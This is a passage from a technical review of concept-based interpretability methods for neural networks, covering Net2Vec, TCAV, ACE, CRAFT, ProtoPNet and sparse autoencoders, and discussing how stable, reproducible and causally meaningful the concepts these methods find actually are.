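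Combining units raised scores five- to sixfold in five self-supervised AlexNets, compared with two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels. This may partly explain why Zhou and colleagues found so few object detectors in self-supervised networks, since counting single-unit detectors misses information spread over many units.

### Comparing vectors within a network

Since every concept vector for a layer has one entry per unit, the vectors can be compared with each other. Fong and Vedaldi scaled them to length 1 and used the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The nearest neighbours of "dog" in conv5 depended on the task:

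| Task | Nearest | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Segmentation | cat (0.81) | horse (0.73) | muzzle (0.73) |
| Classification | muzzle (0.73) | paw (0.65) | tail (0.52) |

The training images probably explain much of the difference. The segmentation vector was never trained to reject photographs of cats, so it could end up representing furry animals in general. The classification vector was trained to separate images with dogs from images without, and images with a labelled muzzle or paw often contain dogs too. For the same reason, the classification vector for "bedroom" was very close to those for "headboard" (0.90) and "bed" (0.85). A small angle between two vectors can therefore mean that the network treats two things alike, that the task never required telling them apart, or that they occur in the same photographs.

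Adding and subtracting vectors also gave some sensible results. "Grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was closest to "sky", and "tree" minus "wood" was closest to "plant" and "flower". The first match is weak, with a cosine of 0.17. By a rough estimate, the closest of 682 random directions in a 256-dimensional space would score about as high. But the closest concept was the right one and the runner-up scored only 0.10, which is evidence against chance.

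### Comparing vectors between networks

The vectors of two different networks can't be compared directly. Unit 66 in one has nothing to do with unit 66 in the other, and the layers may not even have the same number of units. Fong and Vedaldi compared the relations among the concepts instead. For each network, they put the scaled vectors of C concepts into the rows of a matrix W and computed the table of all pairwise cosines, S = WWᵀ. The distance between networks 1 and 2 is the sum of squared differences between their tables:

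D = Σ_a Σ_b (S¹_ab − S²_ab)².

If the cosine between "dog" and "cat" is 0.8 in one network and 0.5 in the other, this pair adds 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 to the sum, because it appears twice in the table. Summing over only one concept's row gives a distance for that concept.

Net2Vec compared 24 sets of vectors for 501 concepts. Eleven networks supplied two sets each, one for classification and one for segmentation. The other two sets came from WordNet, a hand-built database of word meanings, and Word2Vec, a method that learns word vectors from text. The classification vectors were closer to the two language sources than the segmentation vectors were. Two self-supervised networks, one trained on object tracking and the other on sound, had classification vectors quite unlike the rest.

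This distance meets one of the requirements for comparing checkpoints, at least for classification vectors. If fine-tuning only rotated a layer's activation space by Q, the fitted vectors would rotate with it, and since (WQᵀ)(WQᵀ)ᵀ = WWᵀ, the distance would be zero. This doesn't hold for segmentation vectors, because their inputs are thresholded unit by unit. A rotation changes which units are active where, so D could be nonzero for two networks that compute the same function.

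D has other limits with both kinds of vectors. Scaling every vector to length 1 removes any information about how well it works, so "dog" could become much harder to read while its angles to other concepts stayed the same. D is also the same if the earlier and later checkpoints are swapped, so it can't distinguish a loss from a gain. Its unit is the squared cosine, which has no clear relation to an amount of knowledge. Fong and Vedaldi did not compare a network before and after fine-tuning. In such a comparison, D would show that the relations among concepts had changed, and for which concepts they had changed most, but not whether the network knew more or less.

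### Concept activation vectors and TCAV

Net2Vec measures how well a concept can be read from a layer's activations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) added a test of whether the network's output is sensitive to the concept. Instead of an annotated dataset, the user collects examples of a concept, such as 30 pictures of stripes from a search engine, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in a chosen layer. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept examples.

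Kim and colleagues gave each unit a separate weight at every position of its activation map, whereas Net2Vec uses one weight per unit. This makes their vectors very long. A vector for the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 has 100,352 weights, one for each activation.

Let f(x) be the activations of the layer for image x, and g_k the rest of the network, which turns them into a score for class k. The sensitivity of the class to the concept at x is the directional derivative along the CAV v:

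S_k(x) = lim(ε→0) [g_k(f(x) + εv) − g_k(f(x))]/ε = ∇g_k(f(x)) · v.

S_k(x) is positive if a tiny step towards "striped" raises the score for "zebra". The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of a class's images for which S_k(x) is positive. If S_k(x) is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. A TCAV score near 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect, and a score near 0 means that it tends to lower the class's score.

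The score depends only on the sign of each derivative, so a concept with a tiny positive influence on every zebra image gets the maximum score of 1. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a variant that averages the derivatives over the images assigned to the class.

Any set of pictures yields a CAV, which may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5. The test filters out directions with erratic effects, but it is a weak test of importance because so many runs make even small differences significant. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error over 500 runs is about 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 easily passes.

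In two standard ImageNet classifiers, the method plausibly found that "red" mattered for fire engines and "striped" for zebras. It also found that "female" strongly influenced the class "apron", an association that a developer might want to know about. To check the scores against an approximate known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image. The captions were always correct for one network and increasingly random for the others. Each network could rely on the picture, the caption or both, and its accuracy on images without captions indicated which it used. For cabs, all four networks relied mostly on the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture was high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. By comparison, 50 people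 who looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence the output, identified the more important concept only 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent.

The test covers a few classes and two very distinct concepts, so it shows that TCAV can work when the concept is easy to isolate. It doesn't show that a CAV for "striped" or "female" represents only that concept.

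### The same concept, fitted again

A CAV varies with the random pictures used to train it. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that under mild conditions its variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures, and confirmed this on images, tables and text. The variance of the TCAV score often falls at first and then levels off, because some images have a derivative so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV flips its sign. Adding more random pictures to each run doesn't solve this, but averaging the scores of s independent runs divides the variance by s.

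The vectors can differ a great deal at ordinary sample sizes. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) fitted a CAV for each concept 30 times, using the same 60 concept images but a new set of 60 random images each time. With the usual classifier, a support vector machine, the average cosine between two CAVs for the same concept ranged from 0.22 to 0.45 across seven networks. A cosine of 0.4 corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees. The classifiers' accuracy still averaged between 81 and 93 percent. They can be accurate even when their vectors differ because, in a space with 100,000 or more dimensions, many different boundaries separate 120 points equally well.

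Anyone comparing a concept's direction across checkpoints therefore needs to know, as a baseline, how much it changes when refitted on the same checkpoint. Schmalwasser and colleagues obtained steadier directions, with cosines of 0.60 to 0.83, by dropping the classifier and using the vector from the mean of all activations to the mean for the concept images. Their method was also 46 times faster on average, with similar accuracy.

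Because the method was fast, they could follow texture concepts through the training of a ResNet-50, computing new CAVs after every epoch (one pass through the training data). They tracked the accuracy of the CAVs, which avoids the problem of comparing directions. Average CAV accuracy rose during training and jumped whenever the learning rate was cut, at the same times as the network's own accuracy jumped. This seems to show the network learning "striped" and "polka-dotted", provided that an accurate CAV represents the intended concept.

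### Accurate for the wrong reasons

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested that assumption on 148 object concepts in a ResNet-50. They first trained an ordinary linear probe for each concept, for instance on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then ran it on more images without horses, collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one, and used these as the "horse" examples for a second probe. On real horses, the second probe did nearly as well as the first, though none of its "horse" examples contained a horse. Averaged over all concepts, the second probes reached 74 percent accuracy and the ordinary probes 81 percent. The mean cosine between the two probes' directions was 0.62, higher than the cosine between the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet" (0.44).

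The cosine is weaker evidence than it seems, because the procedure selects images that already lie far along the first direction and reuses the same negative examples. Some of what the two probes share may also be relevant to the concept, since a cow mistaken for a horse has four legs and a similar body as well as a pasture behind it. But the accuracy result is harder to dismiss, because a probe trained without any positive examples of the concept still achieves most of a standard probe's accuracy above chance.

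A further experiment suggests that ordinary probes rely partly on the background. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cut out the objects and placed them on random backgrounds, the accuracy of these probes dropped from 83 to 55 percent, barely better than guessing. Some of this drop may be because the network recognises objects less well in such odd composites, but other probes on the same network lost much less. Probes trained to match the object's outline, as in Net2Vec, and restricted to one weight per unit scored lower on normal images (73 percent) but higher on the altered ones (61 percent). The method based on averages, which gives more reproducible directions, did worst on the altered images, at about 54 percent, so a reproducible direction for cars can still respond to roads as much as to the cars themselves.

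The fitted directions still carried some meaning. A small step along the direction for "dog" raised the scores of dog breeds about 70 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for most other classes. This held for all the types of probes tested. In several late layers, however, the dog breeds did not stand out. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to poor alignment between the direction and the concept, since late layers usually separate concepts well.

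*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) precisely defines some of these problems. A CAV for one concept is entangled with a second if images that contain the second score higher along it than images that don't. If the CAV for "striped" is entangled with "red", its TCAV score may partly measure sensitivity to "red". A CAV can also depend on position. Because it has separate weights for each position, it can represent stripes on the left of an image more than stripes on the right. CAVs from two layers generally can't have the same effect on the network for every input, so a TCAV score describes one layer, not the whole network. The paper recommends testing several layers and checking related concepts for entanglement. It also reports that, in a network that classifies skin lesions, the choice of negative examples could substantially change what a CAV meant.

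These findings matter for measuring how training changes a network. If a probe for "horse" relies largely on grass, fine-tuning on scenes could raise the probe's accuracy by improving how the network represents grass, even if the network's representation of horses deteriorates.

### One vector for many kinds of car

Even a well-aligned vector is an average over many images, so it doesn't show how a concept's representation varies between them. Mikriukov and colleagues studied this variation by fitting a separate vector for each image, using almost the same loss as Net2Vec, to separate the object in that image from the background. They did this for thousands of objects, using six image classifiers and object detectors, and then examined how the vectors were distributed.

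The vectors for "car" formed groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars in the two object detectors. The four classifiers had only the first two groups, perhaps because their training images mostly show one large object. Groups from different concepts also overlapped. More than 20 percent of the time, a vector's nearest neighbour belonged to another concept, and cars, trucks and buses were especially mixed. Some of this overlap came from the annotations, which sometimes outlined the same vehicle once as a car and once as a truck. Backgrounds also contributed, since each vector depends on what surrounds the object. People playing tennis and people surfing formed separate groups, which may reflect courts and waves as much as different ways of representing a person.

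When Mikriukov and colleagues averaged the vectors within each group and used the best-matching average, the outlines were as good as Net2Vec's or slightly better. A single average over all images of a concept did worse than Net2Vec, and about as well as a version of Net2Vec limited to 16 units. The best single unit did worst.

Comparing checkpoints by one vector per concept could miss a partial loss. The IoU adds up pixels over all images, so one car that fills half of a photograph counts as much as 50 distant cars that cover 1 percent each. If fine-tuning destroyed a network's ability to pick out distant cars, the score for "car" might hardly change.

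## Concepts learned automatically: clusters, factors, prototypes and sparse autoencoders

Network Dissection, Net2Vec and TCAV start from concepts that people choose. Other methods search a layer's activations for recurring patterns instead. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, treats this search as one general problem, dictionary learning. The task is to find r directions d₁, …, d_r such that every activation vector a is approximately a weighted sum of them:

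a ≈ u₁d₁ + u₂d₂ + … + u_r d_r.

The directions are the concepts, and u_j is the amount of concept j in the input. The methods differ mainly in which amounts they allow. For each input, clustering sets one amount to 1 and the rest to 0. Non-negative factorisation allows any amounts that are not negative, and a sparse autoencoder allows only a few amounts above zero for each input.

### Clusters of image segments

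Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE, which finds concepts for one class of an image classifier at a time. For "police van", it needs the trained classifier and some photographs of police vans. In their experiments on 100 ImageNet classes, the procedure was as follows:

1. Cut each of 50 photographs of the class into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The coarse segments tend to capture whole objects and the fine ones textures.
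2. Fit every segment to the classifier's input size, with grey around it, and record its activations in a late layer.
3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with k-means, which alternates between assigning each segment to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its members.
4. Keep the 40 segments closest to each centre, and drop clusters that are small or come from only a few photographs.
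5. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its segments as the concept examples.

ACE outputs at most 25 groups of segments, each with an importance score. Fifty photographs yield 50 × 145 = 7,250 segments, and ACE keeps no more than 25 × 40 = 1,000 of them. Discarding the rest makes the clusters cleaner, but a pattern that matters in only two or three photographs will not appear in the results.

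Ghorbani and colleagues chose to use 25 clusters. They also tried an algorithm that chooses the number automatically, but it typically produced between 30 and 70 clusters, which they then had to merge, and they preferred the results with 25.

In a test of ACE's clusters, 30 people tried to find the odd one out among six images. They were right 99 percent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 percent for hand-labelled concepts from Broden. They agreed less about what the concepts were. When they described a group of segments in one word, an average of 56 percent chose the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". So an analyst who names a cluster adds an interpretation that the clustering doesn't supply.

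Other tests measured how the concepts affected the classifier. On 1,000 new images, removing the segments of the five most important concepts made the classifier fail on more than 80 percent of the images it had got right. Showing it only those segments restored roughly 80 percent of its original accuracy. This is good evidence that the segments matter, but weaker evidence that ACE grouped them correctly, because removing five concepts can remove most of the object. Ghorbani and colleagues also pasted segments from a class's top four concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the classifier still named the class correctly more than 80 percent of the time. A patch of zebra skin was enough for it to predict "zebra". For "basketball", players' jerseys were more important than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images the researchers inspected contained a jersey.

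ACE can go wrong at each stage. The segmentation may cut through an object, and the clustering can group segments that look unrelated to people because it measures similarity using the network's own activations. These incoherent clusters were rare and never among the top five for a class. Duplicates are a bigger problem for counting concepts. In one class, ACE found wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network represented them differently or the algorithm had split one concept into three.

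### Factors of the activations

Clustering puts each crop in only one group, even if it shows a dog on grass and belongs in two. CRAFT (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) instead describes each crop as a mixture of concepts. It also uses ordinary rectangular crops, because ACE's grey filling may affect the activations.

CRAFT starts with images that the network assigns to a class, including those it assigns wrongly, and cuts crops from them. It averages each unit's activation over all positions, so that each crop becomes a row of p numbers, one per unit. The rows of n crops form a matrix A. Its entries must not be negative, which holds for the many layers that replace negative values with zero. Non-negative matrix factorisation then looks for two smaller matrices, U with n rows and r columns, and W with p rows and r columns, that minimise

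½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with no negative entries in U or W.

Each column of W is a concept vector. Each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one crop. Because neither matrix has negative entries, concepts cannot cancel each other out.

In an invented example, three units respond to fur, fine texture and green. The three crops are "dog", with the vector (2, 1, 0), "grass", with (0, 1, 2), and "dog on grass", with (2, 2, 2).

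| Crop | Activations | Amounts of "dog" and "grass" | Amounts of "dog" and "dog on grass" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | (2, 2, 2) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 3 | (6, 4, 2) | 3 and 1 | 2 and 1 |

For crop 3, for example, 3 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 2) = (6, 4, 2), and 2 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (2, 2, 2) gives the same result. Both factorisations reproduce all the activations exactly, so the reconstruction error cannot be used to choose between them. Yet crop 2 contains one unit of "dog" in one factorisation and none in the other.

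The ambiguity arises because grass never appears without a dog in these crops, and it also affects new images. For a new image x, CRAFT keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative amounts u that minimise ½‖f(x) − uWᵀ‖² (non-negative least squares). Suppose an empty lawn has activations (0, 1, 2). If the concepts are "dog" and "grass", the amounts are 0 and 1, and the fit is perfect. If they are "dog" and "dog on grass", the best available amounts are 0 and 0.5, which reconstruct the lawn as (1, 1, 1). An analyst would read half a unit of "dog on grass" from a photograph without a dog.

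The analyst also has to choose r. In the example, two concepts fit perfectly, but so do three, if each crop becomes its own concept. A single concept accounts for 97 percent of the sum of squared activations. Fel and colleagues set r to 25 in all their experiments, so finding 25 concepts for "chain saw" is no evidence of how many the network has.

If a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10 percent of crops that contain the most of it and factorises their activations in an earlier layer. This splits the concept into sub-concepts. CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score with a total Sobol index. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number M_j between 0 and 1, runs the rest of the network on the altered activations, and records the output Y. The importance of concept i is

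S_i = E[Var(Y | all M_j except M_i)] / Var(Y).

This is the share of the output's variation that remains, on average, when all the other concepts are held constant. It includes the effects that concept i has only in combination with others.

The main human study tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's output. In each of three sessions, participants saw five images with the classifier's answers and an explanation, then guessed its answers on seven new images without an explanation. The scores below are their accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so 1 means the explanation didn't help.

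| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best heat map of influential pixels | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

CRAFT helped participants a lot on huskies and wolves, where the aim was to notice a bias in the classifier. On leaves, it was only slightly better than the best heat map. On foxes, where the aim was to understand complicated errors, participants did worse with either concept method than with no explanation.

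In another study, people looked for the odd one out among five image crops from the same class. Machine learning experts found it 70 percent of the time and non-experts 61 percent, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. With sub-concepts, the figures rose to 75 and 67 percent, though only the non-experts' improvement was statistically significant. These results are much lower than ACE's 99 percent, but the two tests used different images and questions.

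Fel and colleagues tested fidelity by removing concepts from UWᵀ one at a time, most important first, and measuring how fast the class score fell. On 100,000 images, it fell faster when they ranked concepts by Sobol index than by TCAV score. The same was true when they replaced their factorisation with others, such as principal component analysis. The test therefore supports the Sobol index as a measure of importance more than it supports the particular concepts.

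CRAFT's algorithm updates U and W alternately until it reaches a local minimum, and Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the solution may not be unique. They are reassured by the low variation between runs in the fidelity test. But two runs can find different concepts and still have similar removal curves. This would happen with the two factorisations of the three crops if the removed concepts mattered equally.

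ICE factorised activations before CRAFT did. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes it as using a separate row for every position in every image, with all positions sharing the same concept vectors. Fel and colleagues object that ICE treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts, which is hard to reconcile with this description.

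### Prototypes learned during training

ACE and CRAFT explain an existing network. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) instead introduced ProtoPNet, a network that has to classify images by comparing them with learned examples. Jiang and colleagues cited a classifier of this kind as their example of learned concepts.

ProtoPNet's convolutional layers turn an image into a 7 by 7 grid with a vector z at each position. A prototype p_j is a vector of the same length. The network computes the similarity between them as

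log((‖z − p_j‖² + 1) / (‖z − p_j‖² + ε)),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest similarity among the 49 positions. The last layer adds these similarities up, with a weight for each prototype and class.

Training has three stages, which the researchers can repeat. First, they train the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. The loss penalises wrong answers, and it also pulls at least one patch of every image towards a prototype of the image's class and pushes all patches away from the prototypes of other classes. Next, they replace each prototype with the vector of the nearest patch from a training image of its class, so that they can show people the patch it represents. Finally, they refit the weights of the last layer,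 with a penalty that discourages reasoning such as "this is a woodpecker because it doesn't look like a sparrow".

Chen and colleagues classified photographs of 200 bird species using networks with ten prototypes per species. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched one prototype with a similarity score of 6.5, and the wing matched another with a score of 4.4. Accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points lower to 2.9 points higher than that of the same network without prototypes, depending on the architecture.

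The similarities determine the output, which is a clear advantage over an explanation added afterwards. But a patch doesn't show which of its properties matter: a blue wing may match because of its colour, shape or texture. To make this easier to judge, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, illustrate each prototype with several patches, which might all be the same shade of blue. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) note in *This looks like what?*, a review of 53 papers, that the viewer still has to work out what the patches have in common. They also describe a bird classifier that gave similarities between 0.960 and 0.993 to prototypes that a person may find quite unlike the bird.

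Researchers again have to choose the number of prototypes in advance. A fixed number per class produces duplicates because related species share many parts. Some prototypes also match only the background. Elhadri and colleagues conclude that nobody knows how to find the best number. Adding prototypes lets a model learn more meaningful parts but makes the set harder to read. Each prototype also depends on the convolutional layers below it. If further training changes these layers, the stored vector no longer equals the activation of the patch that illustrates it, unless researchers repeat the replacement step.

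### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most common way to find concepts in research on language models. It is motivated by the superposition hypothesis that a layer can represent many more features than it has units, as long as only a few are present at once. SAEs therefore have many more latents than the layer has units. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 activation vectors, which have 768 entries.

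The input is one layer's activation vector h for each token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. The encoder turns h into the amounts z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of h:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions. Training adjusts both parts together to minimise the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖², but without a further rule most latents could be active all the time. One solution is to use ReLU for σ, which replaces negative values with zero, and add α(z₁ + z₂ + …) to the loss. A larger α leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. A TopK SAE instead keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and the encoder computes 0.2, 3.1, 1.4 and 2.6, only 3.1 and 2.6 remain, so ĥ = 3.1d₂ + 2.6d₄ + b_dec. A third type, JumpReLU, has a separate learned threshold for each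 latent.

An SAE's encoder computes the amounts in one step, whereas CRAFT has to solve a new optimisation problem for each input. This makes dictionaries with tens of thousands of entries practical. Since people can't inspect so many, researchers usually have a language model read passages that activate a latent and write an explanation of the latent. They then test whether a language model can use the explanation to predict which other passages activate the latent. The success rate is the latent's automatic interpretability score.

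| Method | What represents a concept | How a new input gets its amounts | Number of concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACE | A cluster of segments | Each segment joins the nearest cluster | 25 per class, before filtering |
| CRAFT | A column of W | Non-negative least squares | 25 per class |
| ProtoPNet | The vector of a training patch | Highest similarity at any position | 10 per class |
| SAE on GPT-2 | A column of W_dec | Encoder and sparsity rule | 16,384 per layer |

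### Good scores without the right features

An SAE can reconstruct activations well even if it has learned the wrong directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, showed this with artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained 71 percent of the variance. But three types recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and TopK, the best, recovered 43 percent. Almost all the directions they recovered were those of the most common features.

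When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, which applies the limit across a batch of inputs instead of to each input, recovered 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about two-thirds of the variance. The true directions in this test were random and independent, which those in a real network probably aren't, so the percentages may not apply there. The more general result is that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct much of its input without recovering the true features.

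Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had random components. In one version, each decoder direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of how well single latents identify known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted editing. An SAE can therefore score well without directions that match the network's. This doesn't mean the constrained SAE's latents were random, because it could still learn when each one should be active.

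In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model itself. They trained SAEs on normally trained models and on models with random weights, ranging in size from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The interpretability scores were often similar for the two kinds of model, especially the larger ones. When the researchers replaced each token's input vector with new random noise every time the token appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

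The reason seems to be that a random network still treats the same word consistently. Many latents from random networks responded to only one or a few tokens and were therefore easy to explain. In trained networks, the latents of later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, so the SAEs did find something that training had produced. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that SAEs from a trained model did much better than those from a random one on most tests with known labels, but only slightly better on automatic interpretability. Fel and colleagues found that applying CRAFT to a randomised image classifier yielded concepts based mainly on colour.

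A network that has learned nothing can yield thousands of latents with convincing explanations, so counting explainable latents doesn't measure what a network has learned.

### One network, many dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether retraining an SAE would produce the same latents. They trained several SAEs on the same layer of the same model, with the same data in the same order, and varied only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Since latents have no fixed order, they used an algorithm that pairs the latents of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

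Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared only 42 percent of their latents. With 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, they shared 30 percent. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared latents had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another SAE responded to fragments inside longer words.

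*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) gave a more reassuring result earlier, reporting that its findings were robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose attribute such findings to smaller dictionaries and to the older ReLU autoencoders, which they also found to be more stable. In their own tests, dictionaries trained from different seeds overlapped less when they were larger and more when they were trained for longer.

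Gerasimov and colleagues measured stability for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent of one SAE had a counterpart in the others, with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a counterpart in about 75 percent of runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the two studies used different models, parts of the network and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues didn't also require the encoders to match. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and found that such differences in design make it hard to draw general conclusions about SAEs.

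Stability also depends on the sparsity rule. In the table, "almost always" means in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and "almost never" means in at most 5 percent.

| SAE type | Latents active at a time | Variance explained | Latents that reappear almost always | Latents that reappear almost never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
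| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In the TopK SAEs, more training reduced the share of latents that almost never reappeared, until it levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

These latents were active less often than the stable ones, and their explanations more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them did little harm, even when they removed four times as many of them as of the stable latents. In a randomly initialised GPT-2, most of the stable latents disappeared. Reproducibility therefore distinguishes a trained network from a random one in this case, which automatic explanations may fail to do.

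Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise either. Suppose a layer represents hue as a position on a circle. One SAE might have latents for red, yellow, green and blue, and another for orange, lime, turquoise and violet. Both sets cover the circle, although no latent in one has a close match in the other. In an artificial test, Gerasimov and colleagues confined 20 of 100 known features to a plane within a 32-dimensional space. Latents for these features reappeared in about a quarter of runs, while those for the other 80 nearly always did. The test shows that this mechanism can make latents unstable, but not that it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

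Changing the dictionary size also changes the list of concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask (2025) inserted latents from a large SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, showing that the small dictionary was incomplete, while others could replace latents it already had. Leask also trained SAEs on the decoder directions of other SAEs and found that many latents broke down into combinations of more basic ones.

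Splitting can also change what the remaining latents respond to. Paulo and Belrose describe a latent for words that begin with L, which may fail to activate on "lion" if the dictionary has a separate latent for that word. An analyst who looked only at the general latent could conclude that the network doesn't register the first letter of "lion".

### Attempts to make dictionaries reproducible

One approach restricts where the directions can lie. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) found that small changes to the dataset could considerably alter the dictionaries of ordinary SAEs for vision models. Older dictionary methods were more stable but reconstructed the activations less well. The paper makes every direction a weighted average of real activation vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, which reduced the instability. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*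 (2026) tries to reduce instability by constraining the SAE's weights. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Cho and colleagues obtained more consistent latents by training SAEs on text that the language model had generated itself, since outside text may be unlike anything the model was trained on.

Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those that reappeared most often. After brief training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable latents. However, the method requires training several SAEs to produce one. The final training also made some latents less reproducible again, which suggests that the less stable directions help with reconstruction.

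Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should routinely report consistency. With suitable design choices, they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. Such results don't automatically transfer to other kinds of network. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.35 between matched directions from different seeds and treats the different dictionaries as equally valid.

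The list of concepts from a single run is therefore not a fixed inventory of what a network knows. Paulo and Belrose's two Pythia dictionaries share 42 percent of their latents. Someone who took them for records of the network before and after fine-tuning would conclude that it had lost 58 percent of its concepts and gained as many new ones, although its weights had not changed. A more reproducible method would make this error smaller, but it would not settle how many concepts there are, because every run returns as many as the analyst asks for.

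## Whether a network uses the concepts found in it

Unit labels, concept vectors and sparse autoencoders show that a network's activations track a concept. Whether the concept affects the output depends on the layers that follow. Suppose these layers compute a class score as a weighted sum of the activations, w · a, and a probe has found a direction v, of length 1, that tracks "grass". Subtracting the part of a that lies along v removes grass. This leaves a − (v · a)v and changes the score by −(v · a)(w · v). The probe measures v · a, the amount of grass, but not w · v, which depends on the later layers. If w · v is zero, removing grass does not change the score, however well the probe detects it.

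Most networks are not this simple, so researchers change the activations, run the remaining layers and compare the outputs. The TCAV derivative measures the effect of an infinitely small change. Sometimes the information is in a place where the network later overwrites it. In the counting network of Huang and Chang, one extra vector, the CLS token, collects information from the image patches and is used to produce the answer. By the middle layers, probes could recover the count from this vector with over 90 percent accuracy. Yet replacing it with the vector from an image with a different count changed the answer only when this was done in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the patches were still adding information to it in between.

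A direction can also have a large effect on a network even when activations along it do little to distinguish one type of input from another. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) tests Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text, on 250 navigation problems and 250 logic problems. Changing the activations along one direction had a far larger effect than changing them along any of 100 random directions. But the direction distinguished the two types of problem with only 54 percent accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5 percent for random directions.

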